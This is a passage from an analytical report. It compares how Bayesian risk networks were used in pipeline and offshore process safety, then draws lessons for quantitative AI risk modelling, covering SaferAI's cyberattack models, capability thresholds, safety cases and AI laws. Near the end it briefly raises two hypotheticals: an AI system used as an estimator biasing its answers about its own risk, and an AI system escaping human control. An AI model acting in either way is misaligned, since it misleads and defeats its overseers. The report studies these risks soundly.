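Ayello and colleagues also estimate that MARV would save $12 million a year if it prevented two pipeline incidents annually in California, based on a 20-year average cost of about $6 million per incident. In their data for the latest three years, about 27 incidents cost $18 million in total, or roughly $0.67 million each. At that cost, preventing two a year would save only $1.3 million. The trial did not test whether MARV would prevent any incidents.

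### What became of MARV

In 2018 DNV GL's consultants still ran MARV for clients. The company hoped to license the software eventually, and Southern California Gas had held several discussions about obtaining it for other pipelines. DNV's *Smarter data-driven pipeline risk assessment keeps the gas flowing* (2020) listed projects for Petronas, Kinder Morgan, CNPC and Shell. It described Bayesian networks as practically unused in the pipeline industry five years earlier but now a growing trend. The list of clients suggests that use did grow after the mid-2010s, at least in this niche, though DNV, as a seller, has an interest in describing its market as growing.

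In its October 2021 blog post *Bayesian network models*, DNV still presented MARV as an example of its work. It was also evaluating and using Bayesian networks in other pipeline products. An undated DNV page offers a demonstration of a "test version". It is unclear whether MARV ever became licensed software, or whether any pipeline company runs it without DNV's help. DNV also sells *Synergi Pipeline*, a separate product for pipeline risk in which users can see and adapt the calculations.

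At least one other contractor, the engineering company Oceaneering, entered the same niche. *Using Advanced Analytics to Identify the Most Probable Locations of Corrosion* (2019) presents Oceaneering's network, which helps to find corrosion hidden under insulation. Companies can add it to their existing risk-based assessment systems. MARV likewise complements the industry's standard procedure for assessing external corrosion, which combines records, above-ground surveys and excavations.

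### A blowout tool without a known user

DNV developed SOUL, a demonstrator for drilling blowouts, at about the same time as MARV, and SOUL began using MARV's interface in 2013. Bolsover and Falck explain that the idea came from clients who had to judge every day whether it was safe to carry on.

In their example, an inexperienced mud engineer joins a rig, and the manager enters "low" for the engineer's competence. The probability of a blowout in the next well rises by only about 2%, because the valves that close the well could still prevent one if the engineer made a mistake. When the manager then enters poor audit results for recruitment, training and contractor management, the probability rises much more, because the audits cast doubt on the whole crew and on the design of the well. When one of the valves also fails a test, the risk becomes intolerable.

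A manager who believed that result would stop drilling. But Bolsover and Falck call SOUL a demonstration tool and name no rig that used it. They say its developers did very few of the separate calculations needed to calibrate the severity of each outcome. The team was working on a live data feed in 2013, but SOUL seems to have gone no further than a demonstration.

MARV is a useful comparison because it had the same developer as SOUL and shared much of its software. MARV's forecast of corrosion depth can be checked against a measurement at the next inspection, but a rig manager could drill for a whole career without finding out whether SOUL's blowout probability was right. The manager could check parts of SOUL's network, such as how often a valve fails its test, but not the blowout probability that would justify stopping work.

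### Leaks during maintenance

The Norwegian model Risk OMT had a large potential buyer from the start. Its main developers, Safetec and the University of Stavanger, wanted to estimate how organisation and working conditions affect leaks during manual work.

Analysts grade conditions such as time pressure and technical documentation from A, the best practice in the industry, to F, which is unacceptable. Vatn (2011) explains how the grades change the probability of a human error in *Risk_OMT*, a university course memo. Analysts choose a probability for the best, average and worst conditions, and a formula calculates the rest. Suppose these are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. If every condition has grade D, one step below average, a straight line between the average and worst values gives 0.036. A geometric curve, which Vatn recommends when the range is wide, gives 0.019, about half as much.

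The conditions also affect one another. For example, managers' attention to safety influences that of maintenance staff. A condition that depends on two others, all with six grades, needs a table with 6³ = 216 entries. Røed, Mosleh and colleagues (2009), in *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method*, considered it unmanageable for experts to supply so many numbers directly. They proposed a formula for Norwegian offshore models of this kind:

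P(grade j) is proportional to e^(−R × Zⱼ)

Here Zⱼ is the weighted distance between grade j and the grades of the two parents, and R controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If the parents have grades A and B, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and R is 1, the formula gives about 49% for A, 33% for B and 12% for C, with the rest spread over D to F. Experts choose one weight and R instead of 216 entries, although, as with noisy-OR, most of the numbers in the table still come from the formula, not from the experts.

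One version of Risk OMT kept the fault trees and event trees of a normal QRA and used the network only to adjust the probabilities of human error in them. That would have made it easier to adopt, because companies could have kept their existing analysis. In 2013 Statoil was discussing with DNV and other consultancies whether to include the model in QRAs. *Evaluation of the Risk OMT model for maintenance work* (Gran, Bye and colleagues, 2012) had at least one author from Statoil.

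It is unclear whether the talks led to routine use. Statoil, now called Equinor, still buys conventional data. DNV's *Recommended failure rates for pipelines* (2025) updates general failure frequencies for Equinor to use in risk assessments. That report covers pipelines, so it doesn't show that Equinor rejected Risk OMT for maintenance on platforms.

### Eni's test against its own bow-tie tool

The study of deteriorating barriers by DiMaio and colleagues has the clearest comparison between a Bayesian network and a method already in use. Eni funded the study as part of a multi-year project, and the researchers compared their network with Eni's standard bow-tie tool. They applied both to a vessel that separates gas from liquid at a "representative" onshore plant.

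The data were uneven. For the control system, the researchers had 1,770 pressure readings from one year, and for other equipment they had failure databases. For procedures and organisation, they asked 11 experts to estimate yearly leaks without any barriers, and then with a particular barrier in good or middling condition. Their estimates without barriers ranged from 0.14 to 100,000 leaks a year.

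Some of that disagreement cancels out, because the barrier's failure probability depends on the ratio of leaks with the barrier to leaks without it. But for one barrier in good condition, the ratios still ranged from one in a billion to 0.86. One expert expected 5,000 leaks a year with that barrier in good condition and 0.01 with it in worse condition. The experts almost certainly understood the question differently, yet the researchers combined their answers into a single failure probability of 0.31.

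Both the network and Eni's tool rated the risk of each type of fire and explosion as low. The researchers then assumed a second year of indicators, in which most barriers did worse, and the probability of a flash fire rose more than fourfold. The purpose of the study was to make this kind of update easy, and the network did so. The researchers do not say whether the increase would have changed the risk rating, and they report no decision that Eni made with the network.

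### Ten years of diagrams, then none

DNV's business risk unit in Norway used influence diagrams to analyse project risks from about 1995 to 2005, then returned to traditional project management methods. According to Næss and Hanea, this was partly because neither analysts nor clients were familiar with the networks, which could make clients reluctant to understand and accept them.

Unfamiliarity is a strange reason to give after ten years. Perhaps each new client had to learn the method from the beginning, or the few analysts who knew it moved on. Or perhaps the diagrams didn't improve decisions enough to be worth explaining, and "unfamiliar" was a polite way to say so. The account is brief and was written in retrospect in 2013, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

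### Comparing the cases

| Case | Decision | Main data | Who paid | User | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elf platform, 1999 | Which explosion protection to fit | Wind records, simulations, engineers' judgement | Elf, presumably | Elf | One study; Elf's choice not reported |
| Ship navigation, from 2002 | What equipment to require | Analysts' model, expert review, some accident statistics | EU for the first project; later funding not reported | Norway and the IMO | Network reused once; IMO later required electronic charts |
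| MARV, by 2013 | When to inspect pipelines and what data to collect | Pipeline records, corrosion models, inspections | California for one trial; otherwise DNV and probably its clients | Pipeline companies | Repeated projects; success reported by the developer |
| SOUL, 2012 | Whether to keep drilling | Experts, audits, equipment tests | DNV | Rig managers, in theory | Demonstrator; no user named |
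| Risk OMT, by 2011 | How to reduce leaks during manual work | Leak history, grades, expert weights | Not reported | QRA analysts, in theory | Statoil interested; routine use unclear |
| Eni barrier study, 2021 | Which barriers to improve | Pressure readings, databases, 11 experts | Eni | Eni's safety staff, in theory | Same rating as the existing tool |
| Project-risk diagrams, about 1995–2005 | How to manage project risks | Not reported | Clients, presumably | DNV's analysts and clients | Dropped for familiar methods |

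The project-risk diagrams are hard to reconcile with the view that industry simply lags behind a better method, because DNV's analysts had used the method for years before they gave it up. No process safety rule forced them to, so regulation can't explain the decision either. In pipelines, DNV even expects regulation to increase the use of Bayesian networks, because American regulators are moving towards requiring companies to quantify their risks instead of just ranking them.

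Eni's result fits the view that simple methods suit the decisions, since its existing tool gave the same rating with less work. Elf's decision does not fit that view, because its options interacted in ways that LOPA can't represent. SOUL and Risk OMT give some support to the complaint that researchers stop before a model is ready to use. MARV, which DNV kept developing and testing, also supports that complaint, because companies kept commissioning work with it.

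### What the lasting cases share

Only MARV was clearly used repeatedly by industrial companies, though the navigation network was used twice. A narrow question may have helped both, but it can't be enough on its own, because SOUL also dealt with a single hazard. Having a single expert buyer doesn't explain the difference either. Elf and Eni were expert buyers, but neither is known to have used its network again, while the navigation studies had several partners and an international audience.

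The lack of an established alternative explains the use of Bayesian networks in the navigation studies better than it explains the use of MARV. Accident statistics for cruise ships were too sparse to serve as an alternative, but pipeline companies already had inspections, risk scores and standard assessment procedures. MARV made those inspections more useful by helping companies decide when to do them. The project-risk diagrams, in contrast, were dropped in favour of methods that clients already understood.

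The most convincing explanation for MARV's survival is that pipeline companies can check its corrosion forecasts against inspection data within a few years. A good forecast can also save a company the cost of an inspection, and the same corrosion model works, with adjustments, on many pipelines. The navigation network had no such check, but it only had to inform one set of rules, and nobody needed to rely on it every week.

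This explanation rests on one successful product whose developer reported most of the results. Oceaneering's tool suggests that Bayesian networks in general, not just DNV's, are suited to modelling corrosion. But even a company that buys a corrosion forecast every year may have no reason to trust a network's estimate of how often a tank will catch fire.

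## What the history predicts for AI risk modelling

Pipeline companies can check a corrosion forecast at the next inspection, but AI risk modellers often have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened. They also have little earlier work to build on. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published risk models explain how an AI system's hacking skills might lead to harm. The two main proposals for using Bayesian networks date from December 2025 and January 2026, so it is too early to judge them by how many companies use them.

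### Nine models of cyberattack

The more developed proposal comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps. The modellers choose a scenario, break it into quantities that experts can estimate, and work out how much harm attackers already do without AI. They then choose a test of AI capability, ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a system that did well on the test, and combine the answers. For cyberattacks, the main formula is

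yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the damage would rise about fivefold, to $51 million.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The models divide the chance of success into as many as 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and combine everything in a Bayesian network. They measure AI capability with Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The experts imagined an AI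 system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty, and estimated each quantity for attackers who had it.

The model of ransomware attacks on small companies took a lot of expert time. It had ten quantities and five levels of capability, so each expert made 50 estimates. They gave a range and a degree of confidence for each estimate, then revised them after a discussion. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. SaferAI estimates that one such exercise costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks.

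For the other eight models, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five security specialists. The team could compare its estimates with those of the human experts on the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. Such differences multiply, so if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage per success were all 70% lower, the estimated total would be about 37 times lower.

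In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The team presents its figures as illustrations and advises against using them for decisions.

SaferAI also tested its review process by changing three of the 12 probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer and three changed numbers, but researchers who build networks for process plants could easily copy it.

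### Steps that succeed together

SaferAI's networks do less than the network for the invented tank. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that users can't work out from them how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. The networks calculate forward from capability to damage, much as a LOPA does from a cause to an accident, but they use ranges instead of single figures.

Dependence could matter far more here than it did for the tank, because an attack can have many more steps. Suppose an attack needs ten steps. Half of the possible targets have weak defences, against which each step works with probability 0.9, and half have strong defences, against which it works with probability 0.1. Each step works half the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives the attacker a chance of about 0.1%. The true chance is

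0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.17

or nearly 180 times higher. Ignoring strong dependence at the tank changed the result by a factor of only 3.25.

SaferAI avoids most of this error by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the example, one success makes it likely that the target is weak, which raises the chance of the next success to 0.82. The result is 0.5 × 0.82⁹, or about 8%, which is half the true figure. The team argues that conditioning on the previous step is enough because a single failure ends the attack, but nine successes in a row are stronger evidence of a weak target than one. If experts instead assumed that every earlier step had succeeded, the product would be exact. This would need no extra tables, but the experts would have to update their estimates in their heads, which a fuller network would do for them.

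AI capabilities are another source of dependence. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI's networks capture some of this dependence, because the same test score affects several steps. Modelling every link separately would soon take a lot of work, since ten quantities have 45 pairs.

### What chemical plants can show

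*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes a different use for networks: deciding when an AI system has become too dangerous. Its network would combine information about attackers' abilities and defences to estimate the probability that the risk has crossed a limit. For illustration only, the paper sketches a phishing example in which the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. The researchers found plenty of information for small trial networks like this one, but extracting and combining it would take much more work.

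In support, the paper cites the chemical industry and other fields with scarce data, where it argues that people have used networks effectively. "Effectively" could mean that a network gave a sensible answer in a worked example, that its forecasts came true, or that it helped someone make a better decision. The research model of domino effects that the paper cites shows only that a network can give a sensible answer in a worked example. Published networks for process plants far outnumber the known cases of use, so the record offers little evidence of accurate forecasts or better decisions.

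The paper cites research on ship collisions, but DNV's Bayesian networks for ship navigation would have supported its case better. They reached the International Maritime Organization, which later required some of the equipment DNV had used them to assess.

A second weakness of the inference is that MARV, the one network that industrial companies clearly used repeatedly, had inspection data to correct its forecasts. Its history is a reason to expect networks to stay in use where forecasts can be checked against measurements. But it is weak evidence about fields without measurements, where the paper suggests networks could help most.

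The paper says networks can produce meaningful results from scarce data, but it also recommends starting with cyber risk because a network needs a strong evidence base. The second argument fits the industrial record better. A network produces a probability whether its tables contain measurements or guesses.

The paper's comparison with other methods also favours networks less than it suggests. It criticises Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each input and repeats the calculation many times, for typically needing historical data. But SaferAI ran such simulations on expert estimates.

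However, the paper recommends more validation than most of the process safety literature included. It proposes several tests, including checking whether a network predicts new incidents from the information available before they happened.

### Doubts about complexity

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Some doubted that the available data justified more complex models. They thought a detailed network might give a false sense of accuracy because its results could depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. The report doesn't give the number who held this view, but its writers include people behind both network proposals, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate these doubts.

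The experts thought it was useful to combine several rough sources to get an estimate of at least the right order of magnitude. They also expected the field to need several models, because a model used for judging whether a system has crossed a threshold may be poorly suited to finding which safeguard works best. Two models could give different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order.

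The ASSURANCE exercise gives some support to that hope. Its teams agreed on the most important hazards at the ammonia store even when their frequency estimates differed by factors of thousands. But those teams worked separately, whereas two AI risk models that use numbers from the same experts, or from the same language model, could agree because they share a mistake.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also warns that a set of scenarios can cover only part of the danger, so its total is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe. The QRA at Miller's plant had the same limitation, since the building that exploded lay outside its risk contours.

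### What developers and lawmakers rely on now

AI developers mostly manage severe risks with capability thresholds. A developer describes a dangerous ability, tests each new system for it, and promises certain safeguards if the system has it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* collects the thresholds for cyberattacks that developers had published by 2025. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, included a model that could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Many of the thresholds depended on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which are open to interpretation.

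A few developers used numbers, but none of these is a probability of harm. Magic, a small company, referred to a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta referred to flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold of more than doubling productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later removed it without any known explanation.

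Developers have also begun to write safety cases, which in AI are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. According to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have started to build them into their frameworks. Researchers who tried to put probabilities on such arguments found that the main conclusion is only as certain as all its supporting claims together. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is about 90% certain. A risk model could supply evidence for some of those claims, so developers do not have to choose between safety cases and Bayesian networks.

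In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still found that frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and truly independent audits. It urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but on this point its assessment matches that of the researchers who propose Bayesian networks.

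The laws that apply to these developers largely leave the choice of method to them. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. California's SB 53 requires developers to set thresholds for risks that could contribute to more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* interprets the law as requiring measurable thresholds, but developers could meet that requirement with a test score, without calculating a probability.

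New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Commission is also paying for risk models. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes a €9 million tender, in six lots, for technical help with assessing systemic risks. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would provide the EU's AI Office with threat models, tests and assessments of leading AI systems. The consortium includes SaferAI and SecureBio, which announced its part in February (SecureBio,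 2026). The contract gives SaferAI, one of the main advocates of Bayesian networks, an early chance to influence what the regulator expects. It doesn't show that the Commission has chosen Bayesian networks, because a threat model need not contain any probabilities.

### Estimating the parts or the total

Another objection to SaferAI's models is that experts should not estimate separate steps at all. In an online discussion, one critic proposed describing a new AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year. Their answers could allow for effects that the formula leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and victims improving their defences after losing enough money. The critic also thought that agreement on narrow questions could mislead, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total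 must disagree with how the modeller combined the steps.

SaferAI's side replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate only the total may each have a different attack in mind. Estimating the parts also shows which step contributes most to the risk. They cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking up a question improved people's estimates, but accepted that the results might not carry over. They hoped to try both approaches but had so far lacked the time and money.

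In SaferAI's method paper, Murray and colleagues concede part of the objection, warning that a model made of specific steps will miss some routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall estimate. Evidence from process safety supports both sides. In ASSURANCE, the teams with detailed models disagreed far more than the other teams did about the truck unloading arm, but far less about the pressurised tank.

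Breaking a question up should help when people know more about the parts than about the whole. With ransomware, they may know more about the whole. Police and insurers have some idea of yearly losses, but hardly anyone outside the criminal groups knows how often attackers fail at a particular step. That supports the critic on estimating the size of the risk, but a company choosing between two safeguards would still need estimates for the steps those safeguards affect. SaferAI could test the two approaches by collecting direct and step-by-step estimates of the coming year's losses and comparing both with reported losses.

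### Four predictions

Each explanation for the gap in process safety implies something different about AI.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry lags behind a better method | Developers with the money and skills adopt networks soon after good examples appear | Skilled developers try good networks and go back to simpler methods |
| Simple methods suit the decisions | Threshold tables persist, perhaps with rough numbers added | Developers repeatedly change release decisions because of something only a network showed |
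| Research has not delivered usable models | Papers multiply, but use follows only where somebody tests and maintains a model | A tested, well-maintained network finds no users |
| Rules and past investment hold methods in place | The first method that regulators accept lasts, even after better ones appear | Developers drop an accepted method within a few years, or avoid networks even where no rule applies |

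We will learn little if threshold tables simply persist, because the last three explanations all allow for it. We would learn more if they persisted after somebody had published a network with a good forecasting record. That would count against the view that research is to blame, and support the view that simple methods are enough or that rules favour them.

A developer's private decisions could then help to distinguish between those two explanations, because no law tells a developer how to decide internally whether to delay a release by a month. If developers used Bayesian networks for such decisions but published threshold tables, rules would be the more likely explanation for the tables. But outsiders seldom see how developers make these decisions.

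The prediction about rules may be tested first. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks, which many developers were already writing around capability thresholds. Guidance on these frameworks is also growing. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the first report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on applying them to a specific type of risk. LOPA gained a similar advantage from its textbook and its guidance on fuel tanks. If the history repeats itself, threshold tables are more likely than networks to become the accepted method.

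If OpenAI removed its productivity figure because it found that the number added nothing, the removal fits the view that simple methods suit the decisions. But it could equally have removed the figure because a number is harder to reinterpret than a word.

### Where AI differs from process safety

When advocates began recommending Bayesian networks for process plants, companies already had LOPA teams, software and a stock of old QRA models. AI developers are not as committed to another way of calculating risk, so networks could more easily become the standard. But Murray and colleagues describe a simpler rival, already proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, that sorts scenarios into broad bands of likelihood and severity. It multiplies the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Its arithmetic and precision are close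 to those of LOPA, and the process safety record suggests that busy teams would find it attractive.

The lack of generic failure data makes every numerical method harder to use, including the simple ones. Attackers publish little about their failures, victims often hide their losses, and figures for attacks without AI will become harder to find as more attackers use it. But the shortage may put Bayesian networks at less of a disadvantage than in process safety, where LOPA teams could use published failure rates. In AI risk modelling, experts have to supply nearly all the numbers for either method, although a network still needs more of them.

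Adversaries make dependence between defences more important, because an attacker looks for the target or route where several defences are weak at once. This favours networks over simple multiplication. But attackers also react to defenders, and an ordinary Bayesian network can't contain a loop in which attacks lead to better defences, which then lead to different attacks. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed. They also ignore any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. If AI doubled the chance of success and this doubled the number of attackers, the damage would rise fourfold, but a model without the link would show it only doubling. On balance, adversaries seem to count against networks as a long-term record of risk, since somebody would have to keep rebuilding them.

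Rapid change is a better argument for Bayesian networks in AI than it was in process safety, where companies revise their safety studies only every few years. An AI developer may have to decide about a new system every few months. In SaferAI's approach, the developer would only have to enter the new system's test scores, because experts have already estimated what each score implies.

The tests may go out of date before the approach becomes useful, though. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. Once AI systems solve nearly all the tasks, the scores can no longer distinguish a dangerous system from a more dangerous one. The team would then need harder tests and a new round of expert estimates. At the pace of recent progress, the leading systems may already be able to do every task, which SaferAI calls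 the "saturated" case.

Money should be much less of an obstacle than it was for DNV's clients. Even a hundred exercises at $10,000 each would cost $1 million, which is trivial for a leading developer. Experts who understand both AI and the danger in question would be harder to find than the money. It helps that there are few developers and that they face many of the same attackers and potential victims, so they could share one model. DNV's navigation network had a similar advantage.

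Developers' incentives are less favourable. A developer that publishes a high estimate of harm may face pressure to delay a product, and perhaps lawsuits if the harm occurs. Publishing a vague threshold is less risky for the developer. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose dangers in good faith. They also wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge developers' models, and warned against letting the same organisation help build a model and then audit it. Without such measures, wealthy developers could build good networks and keep them private, or choose assumptions that make their products look safe.

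Networks have a chance in AI that they never had in process safety, because the rules are unfinished. If the EU's AI Office accepted a network as a state-of-the-art method, other developers would have an example to copy. It is less certain that the office could assess many different networks. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and that its full powers were due to take effect in August 2026. A small office would have good reason to prefer a standard format. That format could be a standard network, but threshold tables already exist and take less time to read.

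Language models make networks much easier to build, but their estimates can be inconsistent. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine models and could not have obtained them all from nine busy specialists. Yet the language model it used sometimes estimated less harm from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if the system can also solve all the easier ones. One of the human experts also made a mistake, estimating a quantity at a third of its value without AI. SaferAI had one specialist review all the language model's figures for the AI-assisted attacks.

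Newer language models will probably make fewer such mistakes. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises a concern about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed, and a more capable system might bias its answers. Estimates that are easy to produce could also lead AI researchers to repeat a mistake from process safety, where it was already easier to publish another network with guessed inputs than to test an existing one.

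Together, the differences make developers more likely to try networks than to keep using them. Networks are probably best placed to stay in use for modelling common cybercrime. Phishing and ransomware cause losses every year, so modellers can compare forecasts with results. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, something in the model needs review. Loss estimates vary a lot between sources, so this check might catch a tenfold error but miss a twofold one. The incident reports that California and New York require could improve the data over time.

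Researchers could test only some parts of a Bayesian network for engineered pandemics or for an AI system that escapes human control, as with SOUL, DNV's blowout tool. For instance, they could measure whether novices do better at a laboratory task with an AI system's help. They could not check the network's final probability, which a developer would need to trust before delaying a valuable product.
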